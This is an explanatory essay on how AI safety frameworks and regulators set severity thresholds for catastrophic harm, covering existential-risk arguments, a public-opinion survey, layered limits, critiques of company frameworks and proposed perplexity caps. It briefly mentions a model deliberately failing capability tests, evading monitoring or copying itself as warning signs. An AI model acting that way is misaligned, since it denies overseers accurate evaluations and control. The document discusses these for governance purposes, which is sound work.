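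A high severity level also leaves large harms below it to whatever other rules apply. If the limit covers only attacks that could kill thousands of people, one that could kill 900 may be subject only to a transparency law, which can require a developer to describe the risk but not to withhold the model.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) raised two further problems with Anthropic's first policy. First, several models might together cause a catastrophe even though each is below the threshold. If ten developers each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major attack, and each tolerates an increase of 0.1, all ten stay within their limits while the total risk rises by about half a point. Second, companies benefit from defining catastrophe by a higher death toll, because this puts their models in a lower risk class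 with lighter rules. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for the policy's figures and asked why the line should not be at 10,000 deaths, or 100,000.

### An existential bar

The best-known argument for a separate threshold for extinction is Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill another 80 million. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history could lie ahead.

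He expected two groups to agree with him. Utilitarians would count the happiness of everyone who might live in that future. Others care more about science, the arts and moral progress, all of which may have barely begun.

Bostrom put numbers on the argument in 2013. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom concluded that people who want to do the most good for humanity as a whole should prioritize avoiding existential catastrophe. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

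Ord's priority in *The precipice* is similar, but he relies less on arithmetic to justify it. He argues that people also owe it to past generations not to squander what they built, and that humanity can't learn to handle existential risks by trial and error because it wouldn't survive the first error. He estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years.

These arguments can still imply a strict limit. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures will tolerate only a tiny probability of extinction, which could rule out a model with even a remote chance of taking over.

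#### Objections

Some people think only those who exist now should count. For them, the first of Parfit's differences is 99 times the second, so extinction is only about 1% worse than the death of 99% of humanity. They have little reason to tie the limit specifically to extinction, but a very strong reason to tie it to billions of deaths. A 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million deaths on average among people alive today, so they could agree with Bostrom that a model with that risk is too dangerous. They would disagree with him about catastrophes that kill nobody, and about how many present deaths from delayed cures are worth accepting for the sake of future generations.

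William MacAskill and Guive Assadi care about the long-term future but reject maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Maxipok makes sense mainly if most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and they argue that many could be in between. They also argue that decisions made this century, such as who controls advanced AI, could have lasting effects on how good the future is without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

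Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, and its future if it survives would be 40% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.4% of the best possible value (1% × 40%). Raising the quality of the future from 40% to 42% of the best possible adds 1.8% (90% × 2%), more than four times as much. A threshold that counted only existential catastrophes would not cover AI that made the future slightly but permanently worse, such as a system that helped a mildly corrupt elite stay in power forever.

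The objection is a stronger argument against using existential catastrophe to define what matters than against using it to set a practical limit. No evaluator could test whether a model would make the long-term future 2% worse, whereas extinction is at least a clear outcome, and researchers can describe some of the abilities needed to cause it.

#### How people judge extinction

Most people don't share Parfit's judgement when they first hear the comparison. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British adults to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes, then chose which difference was greater: the one between no catastrophe and 80%, or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second found extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant saw one of five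 versions:

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The basic comparison | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences, including recovery if anyone survives | 50% |
| Survivors or their descendants go on to a far better world | 77% |

The first figure may be so low because participants who imagined billions of people dying focused on the victims. In the second and third versions, which removed those deaths or replaced humans with an animal species, about twice as many gave most weight to the extinction itself.

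The last version told participants to assume, as Parfit's argument does, that any survivors would recover and that the future would be worth having. A large majority then agreed with him. This is some evidence that people reject or overlook his premises more often than they reject his reasoning, though it can't show who is right. The wording of the question changed the result by 54 percentage points, which should worry a government that wants to consult the public on severity levels.

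### Layered bars

A regulator can avoid choosing between these positions by attaching a different response to each severity level. A simple scheme might look like this:

| Severity level | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty harm | Novices do much better in laboratory tests with the model's help | Filters on the public version and a published risk assessment |
| Civilizational damage | The model breaks into well-protected infrastructure in supervised tests | Access for vetted users only, after an outside review |
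| Loss of human control or extinction | The model evades monitoring or copies itself in a simulated network | No further training or internal use until an outside body accepts the safeguards |

The earlier example of Carlsmith's sweet spot shows the advantage of a layered rule. On that example's invented scale of capability, AI begins to transform safety research at 60, a model with filters becomes too dangerous for the public at 70, and AI could disempower humanity at 80. For a model at 75, a single limit tied to mass-casualty harm would forbid any use, while a single limit tied to disempowerment would allow a public release. A layered rule could keep the model from the public but let a few hundred vetted researchers use it under close monitoring.

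With layered limits, a regulator also doesn't have to measure different kinds of harm on a single scale. If a bloodless takeover has its own limit, the regulator doesn't need to decide how many deaths it is equivalent to.

In their 2024 survey on thresholds, Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate their agreement with proposals from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts favored different risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22 on average), over a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They also wanted a lower threshold, below which a risk is broadly acceptable and needs no further safeguards (0.91). For risks between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, they thought developers should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90), a principle that British safety regulators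 use.

Respondents were much less sure how many tiers of risk threshold there should be. Having exactly two tiers scored 0.02. Having more than two scored 0.50, with a quarter of respondents neutral. Some answers were also hard to reconcile, perhaps because people interpreted "a single threshold" differently.

Whoever designs the layers has to decide where to put events near a boundary. A computer worm that costs $10 billion and shuts hospitals for a week could reasonably belong in the first or second row of the table, and a developer has an obvious interest in choosing the first. The designer also has to decide how to add risks together. If a model has a 0.09% yearly chance of causing each of five separate disasters, it is within a 0.1% tolerance for each one, but its yearly chance of causing at least one of them is about 0.45%. The designer also has to set a tolerance for every level, so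 a layered scheme needs more value judgements than a single threshold.

### Do safety frameworks assume too much knowledge?

All of these positions assume that a developer can tell roughly how close a model is to a given harm. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers don't know enough to do this. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, but it gives the writers' own views.

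The frameworks examined came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have all since revised them. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. The frameworks also treated test results as a full measure of what a model could do. Tests can prove that a model has an ability but are weak evidence that it lacks one, because better prompting or further training may bring the ability out later, and a capable model may fail on purpose.

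Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where you should avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those you can't yet detect. They think most frameworks attempt the first, some make a start on the second, and almost none do the third. For example, Anthropic said in its framework at the time that it didn't understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, which is a strange reason to leave a danger out of a safety policy.

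They also question whether capability thresholds can be derived from a harm at all. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, but there may be several such sets. A model might help create a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill quickly, or is good at planning and delegating the work. A test for the first ability would miss a model that had only the third.

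Passing a safety test can be adequate evidence for a low severity level but far from adequate for extinction, because the test may have missed a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such a capability, and its test detects the capability nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, there is still a 2.4% chance that it has the capability. If releasing a model with the capability has a 1% chance of leading to disaster, the remaining risk is about 1 in 4,100. For a disaster that would kill fifty people, that is an average of about 0.01 deaths, which many regulators would accept. For one that would kill everyone, the average is about two million.

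Collman and colleagues want developers to publish estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and tests, and the risk they are willing to leave in place. This is in some tension with their emphasis on how little anyone can predict about future AI. They answer that a number can express ignorance, and that an honest estimate would be high and very uncertain. A company could still publish a comfortingly low estimate, but publishing it would at least let outsiders challenge it.

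The critique doesn't favour any one severity level for ordinary misuse. But the three writers think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they doubt that developers can devise adequate safeguards. On that view, a developer should stop, whichever severity level the limit is tied to.

### Limiting capability directly

*People must remain in control of the future* (Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, 30 November 2026) proposes another way to avoid the problem, which is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The reason it gives, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient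 safeguards before passing each one.

The company suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

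A limit of this kind names no harm, but setting the number still means choosing a severity level, because the reason for the number will be a harm. If the worry is novices making poisons, the limit may have to rule out today's public models or allow them only with filters. It can be looser if the worry is a takeover. OpenAI's proposal focuses more on loss of control. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that threshold is, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

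Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes them.

The first is that loss measures only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Four older OpenAI models show how much this matters:

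| Comparison | Loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. His third is that limiting the first stage of training would push companies to do more in the second, where he thinks models are more likely to learn unintended behaviour. In that second stage, models practise on simulated tasks called reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic has thousands of these and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

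Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

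Kaplan proposes instead to track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. The last two of Kaplan's measures still depend on a choice of severity, since they matter mainly to someone who fears losing control of AI. They would be of little use for assessing a model that obediently helped its owner commit mass murder or stage a coup.

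Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to limit how fast AI advances. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving later models. Reece observes that Amodei is more concerned with this speed, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how far AI surpasses people. A delay gives researchers time to find out what a new model can do, which helps at every severity level, but it doesn't determine which findings should stop the model.

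### Who should choose?

So far, developers have chosen the severity levels in their own policies, and hardly any of the experts in the 2024 survey thought they should do so alone. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the least support of all 98, at −1.43. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored only slightly higher (−1.03). Respondents didn't want governments to decide alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

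Distrust of companies' incentives probably explains much of this. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest score in the survey, 1.54. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56.

Schuett and colleagues found less enthusiasm for input from the general public, which scored 0.66, than for input from academic and research institutions, which scored 1.43. Some respondents worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little. That worry is fair for deciding where a capability threshold belongs but much weaker for choosing a severity level, because expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether extinction is 1% worse than the death of 99% of humanity or vastly worse.

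The survey is a limited guide to this choice. Respondents were asked who should set thresholds in general, not who should choose the severity level. They came from the OECD's network of AI experts and from prominent research institutions, so many belonged to the groups that would sit on such panels. The survey took place in September and October 2024, before any of the American laws with a figure of fifty people existed.

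It would be sensible for different people to answer the questions about values and the questions about evidence. Legislators, advised by a broad panel, could choose the severity levels and the risk tolerance for each. Technical experts could work out which capabilities would push risk above those tolerances, and accredited outsiders, the survey respondents' preferred checkers (1.28), could test the models. Companies would still supply much of the evidence but would no longer choose the harm it is judged against. Respondents from the private sector might resist this. On average, they were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the other respondents mildly supported it (0.70).

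OpenAI's leaders have accepted part of this in principle. In 2023 they wanted the limits on powerful AI to be decided democratically, and their November proposal lets society decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Neither statement names a body that could make the decision. A national legislature could decide for one country, but a permanent loss of control would affect every country, as well as future generations, who have no vote.
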